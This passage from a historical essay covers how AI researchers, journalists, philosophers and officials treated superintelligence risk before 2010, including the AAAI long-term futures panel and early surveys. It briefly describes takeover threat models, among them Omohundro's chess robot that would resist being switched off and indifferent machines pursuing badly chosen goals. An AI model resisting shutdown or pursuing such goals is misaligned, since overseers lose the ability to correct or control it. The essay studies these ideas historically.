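Before the first AI winter, researchers had been more willing to discuss the danger. Michie, who had worked with Turing and Good during the war, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. One question was about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered it thought the risk negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few thought it overwhelming. Michie did not say how many people answered, but many experts evidently thought the question reasonable.

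The poll also asked how many years it would take to build computers with the intelligence of an adult human. Müller and Bostrom give the answers as percentages: 1 per cent for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to only 62, so they are probably counts of people. If so, about 60 per cent of those who answered expected human-level machines within roughly fifty years.

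Researchers at AI@50 were far more doubtful, at least on the question later writers usually quote. The audience included all the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop, graduate students with military funding, and a few theorists. They voted with wireless handsets on 39 multiple-choice questions over three days. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed those for three questions from the first day. The table combines the shorter time spans.

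| Question: what is the earliest that ... | Votes | Within 50 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| machines will simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence? | 123 | 19% | 41% | 41% |
| people will understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought? | 89 | 49% | 29% | 21% |
| people will understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought? | 110 | 46% | 40% | 14% |

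The 41 per cent who answered "never" may not all have been rejecting Good's premise. His argument needs only a machine that is brilliant at designing machines, so a voter could answer "never" and still accept it. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) repeats Muehlhauser's caution that some voters may have taken the question's phrase "every other aspect" of intelligence to include consciousness or emotion, and his suspicion that many voters were students. On the same day, only about half as large a share said that people would never understand the brain's operations well enough to simulate thought.

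The survey at AGI-09, the second AGI conference, had the opposite bias. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the answers of 21 people there, all of whom had thought about AGI before. Eleven worked or studied at universities, six of them as doctoral students. The rest came mainly from companies and independent research groups, and one was a patent attorney. The questions were about when AI would pass a Turing test (hold a conversation well enough to pass as human), do the schoolwork of a child of about nine, produce research worthy of a Nobel prize and become superhuman.

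According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. For a machine doing Nobel-quality research, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance by 2045. Most thought that even $100 billion a year in extra funding would make little difference. Several pointed to large projects that had failed because they followed a single approach, including Japan's Fifth Generation. The respondents stood to gain from more funding, which makes their doubts about it more believable.

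Goertzel and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance of a bad outcome for humanity in three scenarios, in which the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company. Four of the 21 put it above 60 per cent in all three. The other answers varied widely, and some respondents worried more about the people controlling the machine than about the machine itself.

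Goertzel and colleagues concluded that the prospect of AGI fairly soon was "not a fringe belief". Their evidence does not support that conclusion, because they surveyed people at a conference on building AGI, who were likely to think it could be built. Their survey does show that some working researchers expected human-level AI within decades and thought it could go very badly. Neither survey used a random sample of AI researchers, so nobody knows what a typical one believed in 2009. The Dartmouth audience was probably closer to typical than the AGI-09 audience, since few AI researchers were trying to build a general intelligence.

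A researcher could also expect AI to succeed eventually and still see no reason to worry. In 2001 Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of a leading AI journal, dismissed the question of whether AI would be friendly. He said that building a reasonably intelligent system was such an enormous challenge that the problem of making it friendly would be "relatively easy to solve". He had good evidence that building such a system was hard, but it did not show that the problem of friendliness would be easy.

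### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

The profession's fullest response to the subject came from its main association, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Horvitz, its president at the time, commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz later told the *New York Times* that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement or assessment", because technology enthusiasts and people worried about intelligent machines were becoming more vocal.

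The panel's remit, which AAAI still displays on its website, was broad. The panel was to consider when AI might succeed, including the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence "in a variety of ways". It was also to review and respond to concerns about loss of human control, consider the economic, legal and ethical effects of capable machines, and discuss guidelines for research and policies that might constrain autonomous systems. The remit cites Good and Vinge as sources of the idea that powerful machine intelligence could bring major changes, and includes a promise to report on "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties.

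Horvitz and Selman assembled a panel of 25 people, nearly all of them prominent in AI research, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. Thrun had spoken at the first Singularity Summit, but nobody on the panel came from the Singularity Institute or FHI. Grosz and Stone, who both served on the panel, write in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that Horvitz intended a "largely field-internal reflection".

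The members worked in three subgroups:

- David McAllester, a computer scientist who headed a research institute in Chicago, chaired the subgroup on the pace of progress, public concerns and control.
- Milind Tambe chaired the subgroup on potentially disruptive advances, which concentrated on the near future. Its members wanted research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and on smoother handovers of control between people and machines. They also feared that criminals or hostile governments would use AI in malicious software that studies its victims before it acts.
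- David Waltz chaired the subgroup on ethics and law. Its members discussed who is liable when an autonomous system does unexpected damage, and what it means for people when a machine seems to care about them but has no feelings.

After several months of emails and phone calls, panel members met at Asilomar on 21–22 February 2009. AAAI's group photograph shows 19 of them. Six members joined Horvitz and Selman in Pasadena on 15 July to present the results to other researchers. IJCAI's conference programme lists the hour-long session in *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

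*Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), an article in *New Scientist*, reports that the panellists all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle. Their estimates of when it would arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion in the foreseeable future, because no existing project looked likely to produce a self-improving system. Panellist Tom Dietterich said, "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries." He pointed out that much AI research was aimed at "idiot-savants", systems that are good at one narrow task.

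The panel's written account, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), came out in August. It described the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Horvitz and Selman contrasted two popular views, a utopian one, naming Kurzweil, and a fear, fed by novels and films, that machines would rebel. They didn't mention Yudkowsky, Omohundro or Bostrom, and so left out the more careful argument that a machine could be dangerous without rebelling, by pursuing a badly chosen goal.

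The panel did recommend more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do, so as to reduce unexpected behaviour. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds. They expected this work to improve understanding of how likely each kind was and what risks it carried. This was sensible, since the Extropians' debate of 1998 had stalled over what the singularity meant.

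McAllester's subgroup also suggested telling people and organisations outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Researchers would explain "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", promote the benefits of AI and turn attention to shorter-term problems that someone could act on. This proposal fit badly with the other one, because if researchers still needed to define an intelligence explosion before they could understand how likely it was, they had a weak basis for assuring the public that it was unlikely. They could fairly offer reassurance about the next ten years without an exact definition, but Horvitz and Selman gave no time limit.

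Horvitz and Selman called their document an interim report and said that the final one had not yet appeared. The final report probably never appeared. A book on the singularity reprinted the interim text three years later, still under the title *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

### How the newspaper story differed from the report

Most people who heard of the panel learned of it from John Markoff's front-page *New York Times* story, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). The story went online on 25 July, before Horvitz and Selman had released their written account. Markoff relied on interviews, and his story differs from their account in several places.

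| Subject | Markoff in July | Horvitz and Selman in August |
|---|---|---|
| Mood of the researchers | "Impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI | "Deep enthusiasm and optimism"; AI scientists find past progress somewhat disappointing |
| Limits on research | The group is debating whether to have them | No mention of limits; a call for more research |
| Choice of Asilomar | A deliberate reminder of the biologists' meeting there in 1975 | Mainly "a fabulous place" to reflect, though partly symbolic |
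| Superintelligence | Researchers "generally discounted" highly centralised superintelligences | Overall scepticism about an explosion, a singularity and large-scale loss of control |
| Jobs | A legitimate concern that machines will destroy a widening range of them | No mention |
| Weapons | Robots that kill autonomously are here or will be soon | The targeting of weapons, as one example of a high-stakes decision |
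| Talking to the public | Scientists should engage people before opposition hardens | Researchers should explain that radical outcomes are unlikely |
| Date of the meeting | 25 February | End of February |

The scientists in Markoff's story worried mainly about crime, jobs, weapons and machines that imitate people. Markoff wrote in his fifth and sixth paragraphs that they thought machines were a long way from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and doubted that a centralised superintelligence would arise. The headline is the most misleading part of the story. A reader who saw only that, or the caption "Servant now, master later?" under a picture of a robot plugging itself in, would have thought that leading researchers feared superintelligence.

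Markoff had a better basis for writing about limits to research than the August report alone suggests. The panel's remit mentions guidelines for research. His account of Horvitz's aims for the panel also includes the suggestion, missing from the August report, that some work might take place in a high-security laboratory.

The comparison with 1975 probably mattered most to Horvitz and Selman. That year, biologists who had halted some of their own experiments met at Asilomar to discuss the risks of moving genes between organisms. Paul Berg, who organised the meeting, told Markoff that scientists should talk to the public early, because opposition to genetically modified food had become very hard to overcome. Horvitz and Selman accepted the parallel on social responsibility, but wrote that "the symbolism stops there". They argued that biologists had faced a sudden and urgent development, whereas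 AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". They published this passage within weeks of Markoff's story and may have added it in response, but they did not say so.

Markoff did not mention the panel's most useful proposal on the subject, which was a request to define an intelligence explosion, or its most questionable one, which was a plan to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely.

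People drew opposite conclusions from the story. Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms* quotes the investor Chris Dixon, who asked whether the newspaper was serious, because the AI researchers he knew were "embarrassed by the lack of progress". *Imagining the Singularity in 1965* (2009) records a blogger's impression that the panel was ignoring superhuman machines in favour of short-term issues, which he did not find very interesting. Two weeks later he read the panel's official remit and was impressed, because it was more ambitious than the story had suggested. Markoff replied on the same blog that he had learned the history of the singularity from his interview with Horvitz, the panel's chairman, so Good's idea reached the front page through someone who doubted the intelligence explosion.

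### McAllester's dissent

McAllester, who chaired the subgroup responsible for control, disagreed with its reassuring conclusion. A few days after Markoff's story, he talked to Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, who described the conversation in a blog post of 31 July 2009. McAllester would not commit to a date for the singularity, but he said that it could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually.

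McAllester expected two milestones. The first, "operational sentience", would be a computer that people can easily converse with, and the public would notice it when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. The second, an "AI chain reaction", would be a computer that repeatedly improves itself. McAllester thought machines would need this second step before they could do everything humans can do, whereas in Good's argument the intelligence explosion starts with a machine that is already superhuman.

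Fortnow did not believe any of it. He thought people have a self-awareness and a way of reasoning that no computer can match, and many of his readers objected. One reader argued from the theory of computation that if machine A can build machine B, then A can also simulate B, so in principle B can do nothing that A cannot. This seems to rule out any machine more intelligent than its maker, but the same reader noted that the argument ignores time. A person could in principle do every calculation that a computer does, but would die long before finishing.

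A reader of the panel's report later emailed McAllester to ask whether anyone had made progress in "sharing the rationale" for the scientists' comfort. McAllester answered that many people had supported that wording. He personally thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction in the next few decades, and added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." He did not mention any progress in sharing the rationale.

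McAllester was one of 25, and his colleagues may have had good reasons to disagree with him. But he had chaired the discussions on this question, so he knew their arguments. He expected a chain reaction and, rather than calling for caution, wanted to cause one, as Yudkowsky had wanted to in 1998.

Horvitz had some doubts of his own. When asked in a later radio interview about the virtual receptionist he had built, he compared expecting it to lead to something that takes over the world with expecting a kite to evolve into a Boeing 747 on its own. But when the interviewer asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, and that he had "mixed feelings". The kite comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the 747 first flew 70 years after the Wright brothers flew a test kite in 1899.

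### Informed judgement or protection of the field

Researchers had good reasons to think that superintelligence was far off. Their predecessors had repeatedly expected human-level machines within a generation and had been wrong each time. In 2009 machines still lacked abilities that any toddler has. Selman, the co-chairman, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, that robots of the time "could not really see or hear anything". He wrote that even Stanley, Thrun's prize-winning driverless car, had driven "blind". Nobody had a program that could usefully redesign itself, and panellists in Pasadena gave this as their reason for doubting an intelligence explosion.

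The votes at AI@50 are good evidence that the doubts were sincere. The voters pressed buttons among colleagues, and the organisers did not publish the results, so nobody had much to gain by sounding more sceptical than they were. Many researchers would also have benefited from exaggerating how close they were to human-level AI, since researchers who are nearly there can ask for a great deal of money.

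But doubts about timing do not justify ignoring the subject. Good and Bostrom had both argued that it deserved attention even if superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon. A researcher who thought superintelligence was fifty years away could reasonably have answered that it was too early to prepare because nobody knew what the machines would look like. Instead of making this argument, Horvitz and Selman reported that scientists were comfortable and proposed reassuring others.

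Concern for the field's reputation helps explain this. Selman recalls that the warnings came from outside AI, and that the panel found them "too alarmist" and perhaps exaggerated. Horvitz (2014), the panel's founder, asked in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a plan for further studies, how premature anxiety about loss of control might slow or shut down valuable research. He also thought that people were already dying because of delays in putting AI to use, for example in hospitals. Grosz (2015), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, lists among the panel's findings that researchers disagreed about loss of control, and that dealing with the media "requires thought and care". The August report records some differences over what research to do, but omits McAllester's dissent and how far apart the members were on timing.

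Self-protection is only part of the explanation, however. If Horvitz had cared only about his association's image, he could have left the subject alone, as earlier presidents mostly had. Instead, he included Good's idea in an official remit, appointed a believer in the AI chain reaction to lead the relevant subgroup and discussed all of this with a reporter. In 2014 he wrote that researchers should address people's anxieties "even if they are unwarranted", and suggested studies that would either show the feared outcomes to be infeasible or find ways to make them less likely.

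Most plausibly, researchers sincerely believed their forecasts that superhuman AI was a long way off, but the memory of two AI winters made them reluctant to discuss what would happen if they were wrong. A reporter or official who consulted AI researchers in 2009 would have learned their conclusion but very little of the reasoning behind it.

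## Why outsiders treated it as fiction or religion

People outside AI could dismiss superintelligence without a researcher's opinion. It reminded them of films and of preachers announcing the end of the world, and it often came with a promise of eternal life. Their jokes and articles saying so are good evidence of what the idea brought to mind, but weaker evidence of why so few people looked any further.

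### Killer robots on film

Writers explaining superintelligence to the public often turned to *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999). In the first, the computer network Skynet tries to exterminate humanity, and in the second, machines farm human bodies for electricity while their victims live in an imaginary world. The explainer *the rapture of the nerds* (2009) moves from Good to HAL, *The Matrix* and Skynet, then mentions an institute that wants to build a friendly AI to "forestall the rise of hostile ones".

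Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried mainly about a machine with no feelings about people either way. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) used animals to illustrate how such indifference can cause harm. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to do so.

The film version of the danger, in which a machine hates people, is much easier to answer. A sceptic can reply that machines have no emotions, or that nobody would build a spiteful one. Neither reply helps against Bostrom's paperclip machine, which has no emotions and whose owners meant well. The films were wrong about the motive, which was the part that sounded silly, but they were right that a machine might fight people. Omohundro's chess robot would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off, and an indifferent machine could end up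 fighting people much as Skynet does.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, complained that many news stories about AI cited the *Terminator* films "as if they were documentaries". He thought reporters knew the films were fiction, but recalled them as something that had happened once and might happen again. He based this on experiments about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or idea one encounters. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and what they thought the actual percentage was. The median guess was 25 per cent after the low number and 45 per cent after the high one. Yudkowsky argued that if a number people believe to be random can shift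 their estimates, a whole film should influence their judgement more.

That is plausible, but he cited no experiment that used a film, and he did not count the news stories. The *New York Times* keywords offer some support, because science fiction was linked to AI in every period from 1986, but they do not show whether the link made readers take the danger less seriously. Without the films, many people might never have heard of the idea.

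Films and novels also tend to leave out how the machine becomes intelligent. *The End Is A.I.*, a Popular Science essay from about 2014, gives several examples. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer starts exchanging data with its Soviet counterpart, and within minutes the two merge into a single all-knowing mind. In Vinge's own novella *True Names* (1981), the machine grows unnoticed out of a security program that the government had abandoned. Someone who knew superintelligence only from such stories had never come across a reason to believe in it and could easily assume there was none.

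The same essayist suggests that people in power may have ignored the singularity because they saw it as science fiction from a science fiction writer. He quotes nobody in power, and Good, a statistician, had published the central argument 18 years before Vinge's column in *Omni*. Vinge did make the mistake easy to make by citing short stories as evidence. But fiction alone does not make a danger seem ridiculous. Asteroid strikes also feature in disaster films, but astronomers can show doubters craters and orbits. Films about AI probably had so much influence because most viewers had nothing to compare them with.

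### The rapture of the nerds

In *The Cassini Division*, a 1998 novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod, a character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", referring to the belief of some Protestants that Christ will lift the faithful into heaven before the last days. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction quotes the line in its definition of "singularity", and most people who discuss the phrase credit it to MacLeod. He seems to have been joking about the hope of uploading one's mind into a computer, but the joke is less hostile than it sounds, because the nerds in the novel turn out to be right.

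Few people who repeated the phrase "the rapture of the nerds" mentioned that. In *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2010), a discussion on MetaFilter, one member pointed out that the words were not straightforwardly negative. Another quoted the comics writer Warren Ellis, who compared Vinge to L. Ron Hubbard, the science fiction author who founded Scientology. By 2012 Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross had used the phrase as the title of a novel. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online conversation with the two authors, a reader remembered seeing the phrase before but could not say where, which suggests that it had become detached from its source.

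Vinge (2010) confirms that the comparison came up in interviews. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a July 2010 talk to AI researchers, he warned that anyone who popularises the singularity will meet journalists, and friends, who ask whether it isn't the same thing as a religious apocalypse. He answered that it depended on the route to the singularity. If engineers put tiny networked computers into every object, the closest religious parallel would be animism, the belief that things have spirits. He saw religious analogies "in all directions", because technology had begun to touch the deepest questions about the mind. Vinge did not say how often journalists had asked, but he had been giving talks and interviews on the subject for well over a decade, which gives his account some credibility.

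People who had met the enthusiasts also compared their ideas to religion. Doctorow, who had spoken at the first Singularity Summit, wrote in an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website that he still did not know whether the singularity was a spiritual or a technological belief system, but that it had "all the trappings of spirituality". A science writer who had debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit called the event "a revival meeting for the faithful" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*.

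The resemblance to religion is a good reason to be suspicious of the forecasts. Many movements have announced that the world would be transformed within their followers' lifetimes, and all of them have been wrong so far. Someone who knows only that a small, close-knit group expects such a transformation, and that some of its members hope it will let them escape death, would reasonably expect the group to be wrong. The group's record on dates was another reason for doubt. Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he had once given a 90 per cent chance of AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and that this now seemed to him "complete gibberish".

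The comparison to fiction or religion is evidence about the forecasters, but a reader who has their argument can judge it directly. Yudkowsky gave the example of a novel in which an asteroid destroys civilisation. A critic may be right to call the novel apocalyptic and immature, but nobody can work out the chance of an asteroid strike that way. Similarly, whether a machine could design a better machine depends on facts about machines.

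The comparison with the Rapture also fits the optimists better than the people who gave warnings. The Rapture rescues believers, but an indifferent machine would have no reason to spare the people who predicted it. Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity Isn't Going to Happen* advises readers to distrust any story about the future that promises what religions promise, and to give more credit to one with complications and many possible outcomes. Kurzweil's promise of endless life does badly on the first part of this test. Vinge's 1993 paper does rather well on the second, because it describes four routes to superhuman intelligence and mentions human extinction.

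### One word for a catastrophe and a paradise

In 2009, "the singularity" had several meanings. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers 2010) reports that Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in 2007. The first, associated with Kurzweil, used the term for accelerating change. The second, associated with Vinge, used it for a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, and the third used it for Good's intelligence explosion. The loosest meaning hardly requires computers. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a joking blog post, identifies the singularity with the industrial revolution and declares it over by the end of 1918. The description fits, because technology grew quickly and unpredictably in those years and transformed human life.

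Eden thought the main damage came from a different ambiguity, the use of "the singularity" for two different scenarios. In one, machines become superintelligent and threaten human existence unless people take precautions. In the other, people merge with their technology, become superintelligent themselves and leave disease, ageing and hunger behind. Eden wrote that this ambiguity caused "endless confusion", obscured the debate and helped to undermine its legitimacy.

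In July 2009 Eden organised a series of talks on the singularity at a philosophy conference in Barcelona, where the speakers included some from the Singularity Institute, and he held another in Munich in October 2010. He recalled that by 2009 it was still unclear which arguments the critics were attacking. He and his colleagues then invited people on opposite sides to write essays for a book, and printed a critic's rebuttal after each one. Eden believed that the concern about AI was legitimate, so he had an interest in blaming the concern's poor reputation on a misunderstanding. The two articles he cites as evidence of confusion in the press date from 2014 and 2015, when the subject was already in the headlines.

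Earlier accounts also mixed different ideas of the singularity. The Singularity Institute's 2006 press release gave journalists two definitions, which *Forbes* combined in 2009. *Singularity Watch*, a comment on the *IEEE Spectrum* issue in the religious magazine First Things, defines the singularity as the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, "Skynet becomes self-aware" and tiny robots give a well-known blogger an athlete's body. The definition is a joke that relies on readers having heard all three ideas.

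Chalmers listed both a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race among the possible results of an intelligence explosion, since a sufficiently capable mind could do either. But someone who heard that the singularity might kill everyone, and then that it would abolish death, could reasonably wonder whether its believers knew what they were talking about. A critic could also refute the predictions of paradise and think he had answered the warnings of catastrophe. People had likewise expected both cheap electricity and ruined cities from atomic energy, and governments took it seriously. They had seen a bomb go off, so confused language could do little harm. The public had never seen a superintelligence and could judge the idea only by how people described it.

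### Immortality, cryonics and nanotechnology

Many people also first encountered the idea alongside other ideas about the future. The Extropians had discussed it with cryonics and nanotechnology, and Kurzweil combined it with a programme for living long enough to live forever. Vinge remarked in 2010 that for twenty years enthusiasts had concentrated on "human-centered possibilities", meaning intelligence amplification, uploaded minds and virtual reality. Even Chalmers, who wanted philosophers to take the intelligence explosion seriously, spent much of his paper on whether an uploaded person would be conscious and would still be the same person.

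This made it easy to argue against machine intelligence with evidence about something else. The science writer who had debated Kurzweil replied by citing the Human Genome Project's disappointing results for drug companies, the failure of several new cancer treatments and the lack of progress against Alzheimer's disease. These were good reasons to doubt that anyone alive would soon become immortal, but they had almost no bearing on whether engineers could build a machine more intelligent than themselves.

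A package of claims is less likely to be true than any one claim in it. If seven independent claims are each 90 per cent likely, the chance that all of them are true is only 48 per cent. An outsider who doubted the whole package was therefore probably right, but learned very little from this about any single claim. The claims were not quite independent, however. If a superintelligence could speed up all other research, great advances in medicine might follow, so a sceptic who found eternal life absurd could conclude that the machine was absurd too. That inference is only as strong as the link between the two, and superintelligence might well turn out to be possible even if immortality does not.

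Association with other fields sometimes also made these ideas more respectable. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) observed that cryonics had promised immortality some decades earlier, and that the public's ethical debate about it had amounted to wishing the customers well. Nanotechnology had since made it "quite respectable" to promise the same thing. Nanotechnology was also the reason Kurzweil appeared before a congressional committee in 2003.

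### Two explanations from the period

Yudkowsky wrote that people sometimes asked him why more people weren't doing something about a danger to humanity if it was real. He answered by citing research on human judgement. People who have lived through small floods do not prepare for large ones, and nobody has lived through an extinction. People also give little weight to the size of a loss. In one study, three groups were asked how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

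Yudkowsky's last suggestion was that people copy one another's calm. Psychologists had let smoke into a room under a door. When people were alone in the room, 75 per cent left to report it. When three people who knew nothing of the experiment sat together, someone reported it only 38 per cent of the time. When one person sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who deliberately ignored the smoke, the figure fell to 10 per cent. He thought that people who ask why nobody is worried about a risk may be looking around for a reaction, as the people in that room did.

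None of these experiments was about AI, and Yudkowsky conceded that there was not yet any experimental research on how people think about human extinction. The comparison with the smoke experiment is also imperfect, because everyone in the room could see smoke, whereas most people who dismissed superintelligence saw no sign of it. The experiment may explain why someone who was privately worried, such as a junior AI researcher, kept quiet among unworried colleagues, but not why an educated newspaper reader wasn't worried in the first place.

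The list of biases can also fit almost any outcome. If people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, they should underestimate human extinction, which has never happened, but overestimate an attack by robots, which they have watched many times on screen. Yudkowsky used both ideas in the same chapter and gave no rule for deciding which effect is stronger. He knew the danger of explaining away other people's opinions, and advised readers to look for the factual errors in a belief before the psychological ones.

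The chapter's only direct evidence about attitudes to AI is Yudkowsky's recollection of his own. When he first considered the dangers of new technologies, he expected more benefit from AI than from anything else, and he felt "not the least anxiety" about it. He later connected this with experiments in which people who heard good news about a technology's benefits also lowered their estimate of its risks, although the news contained nothing about risks. A single recollection proves little, but it fits the optimism of the early Extropians better than the views of sceptics, who expected neither the benefits nor the danger.

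Chalmers asked more narrowly why philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had shown so little interest in the idea. He noted some exceptions, including two symposia that Hofstadter organised, at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Otherwise, he wrote, the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's events. He suggested in a single sentence, without giving evidence, that the idea's highly speculative flavour was "perhaps" responsible.

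Academics may have disliked the forecasts and the people making them. Müller and Bostrom's decision to keep the word "singularity" out of their questionnaire supports this. Speculation alone is unlikely to have put philosophers off, because they engaged in it themselves. Nordmann's 2007 paper quotes the philosopher Alasdair Urquhart's complaint that the philosophy of mind was fascinated by zombies and by humanoids magically created out of swamp matter, and Chalmers was famous for an argument about zombies. But philosophers did not predict that zombies would exist by a particular date.

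Chalmers tried to remove this obstacle by dividing the argument into three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as a person, it will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and this will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and he made an exception for disasters or a decision to stop. Opponents could then say exactly which premise they thought was wrong. His later paper, *The Singularity: A Reply*, responds to a symposium of 26 contributions, so at least some academics were willing to argue about superintelligence when a respected colleague presented the argument in a journal.

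### The case for ignoring it

Nordmann made the most carefully argued case against worrying about distant technologies in a 2007 paper. The paper began as a talk in March 2006 at a forum of the James Martin Institute in Oxford, which was named after the donor whose money also founded FHI. He was mainly criticizing the debate about human enhancement, but his argument also applies to machines, and one of his examples concerns them.

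Nordmann objected to what he called the "if and then". A writer begins with a mere possibility, for instance that machines might one day act more and more on their own, and then says what people must do about it, such as changing the criminal law so that courts can hold machines responsible. By then the writer has dropped the "if", and an imagined future competes for attention with real events. Nordmann thought this was wrong because "ethical concern is a scarce resource". He contrasted it with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water if global warming continues. That warning leads people to ask whether the present trend will last and whether they can change it, which are both questions about the world as it is.

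Other scholars shared his impatience. Grunwald, who wrote about the ethics of nanotechnology, quotes a 2009 article by Nordmann and Arie Rip that criticised ethicists for discussing mind-reading devices while neglecting less dramatic developments that mattered more. Grunwald saw that if they were right, large parts of the field were misguided. Aaronson made a milder case in *The Singularity Is Far*. He thought people knew too little to say much worthwhile about the singularity, and that others were already saying it well. He also warned against believing a forecast just because nobody can refute it, and argued that the lack of a refutation means less the further ahead the forecast is. He asked whether any prediction made before 1950 about the twenty-first century did not now seem mostly quaint.

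Doubters could point to the limits of the machines of the time. Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else. The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam told Popular Science that fifty years earlier people would have expected a chess champion to be a general intelligence that could also write poetry, and that the real one was "nothing like that at all". *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student project at Stanford, similarly says that progress on single tasks is often unconnected to progress towards AGI. Chalmers agreed that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Steven Pinker said in 2008 that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely. In a statement reprinted in The Daily Omnivore's *Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), he listed the domed cities, jet-packs and nuclear-powered cars imagined during his childhood, none of which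 had arrived.

Yudkowsky's chapter gives an opposing example. When the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a chain reaction could be used in a bomb, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" because he thought the possibility too remote to investigate. Cases like this are as easy to collect as cases like Pinker's, and neither set shows which group superintelligence belongs to.

Chalmers had a better reply. He accepted most of what the sceptics said about timing, and would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. But he thought it more likely than not by 2100, and he argued, as Good and Bostrom had, that even a small chance was worth some thought. By itself, that argument would justify attention to any invented catastrophe, however unlikely, as long as it was large enough. It also needs some way to tell credible dangers from incredible ones.

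Nordmann's contrast with global warming suggests asking whether anything in the present could make the "if" come true. For superintelligence, that would have meant studying what a general intelligence requires, how one might improve itself and what signs of progress to look for. The AAAI panel asked for some of this work in 2009. So although Nordmann's argument gives ethicists a reason not to write laws for imaginary robots, it doesn't justify leaving the feasibility of superintelligence unexamined.

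He also described a more patient approach, in which scholars wait for a real problem to appear. In nanotechnology they had waited until scientists raised concerns about toxic particles, and then began a useful discussion of risk. Waiting works well when the first harm is small enough to learn from. Good and Yudkowsky feared that the first harm from a superintelligent machine might be too large for that, so a sceptic who recommended patience needed a reason to think they were wrong.

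Superintelligence also drew little attention away from other problems, since only a handful of people worked mainly on it before 2010. Aaronson saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the subject. A university could have paid for several more without noticeably reducing work on the ethics of existing technology.

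## Why governments did not take it up

Governments paid some attention to superhuman machine intelligence before 2010. One member of the US Congress repeatedly warned his colleagues about it, and Congress mentioned it in a 2003 law. An economist on the staff of a congressional committee devoted a section of a 2007 report to the singularity. A few months earlier, consultants to the British government had raised the question of rights for robots. None of these documents led to an agency, budget or rule for superintelligence.

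### A congressman's question

Bill Joy's warning reached officials quickly. On 5 May 2000, weeks after his *Wired* essay, he spoke at the headquarters of the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research. The military research agency DARPA co-sponsored the talk. *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages* (Jackson 2000) reported that Joy refused to work on nanotechnology.

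Twelve days later Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, brought up intelligent machines in the House of Representatives. According to the Congressional Record, he said that Congress would not do the science but should draw attention "long in advance" to the ethical dilemmas of engineered intelligence that "approaches or surpasses our own". He had opened the evening speech with the World Bank's loans to Iran. He ended by joking that a machine massively smarter than himself might know the right policy for the World Bank, and the House then went into recess.

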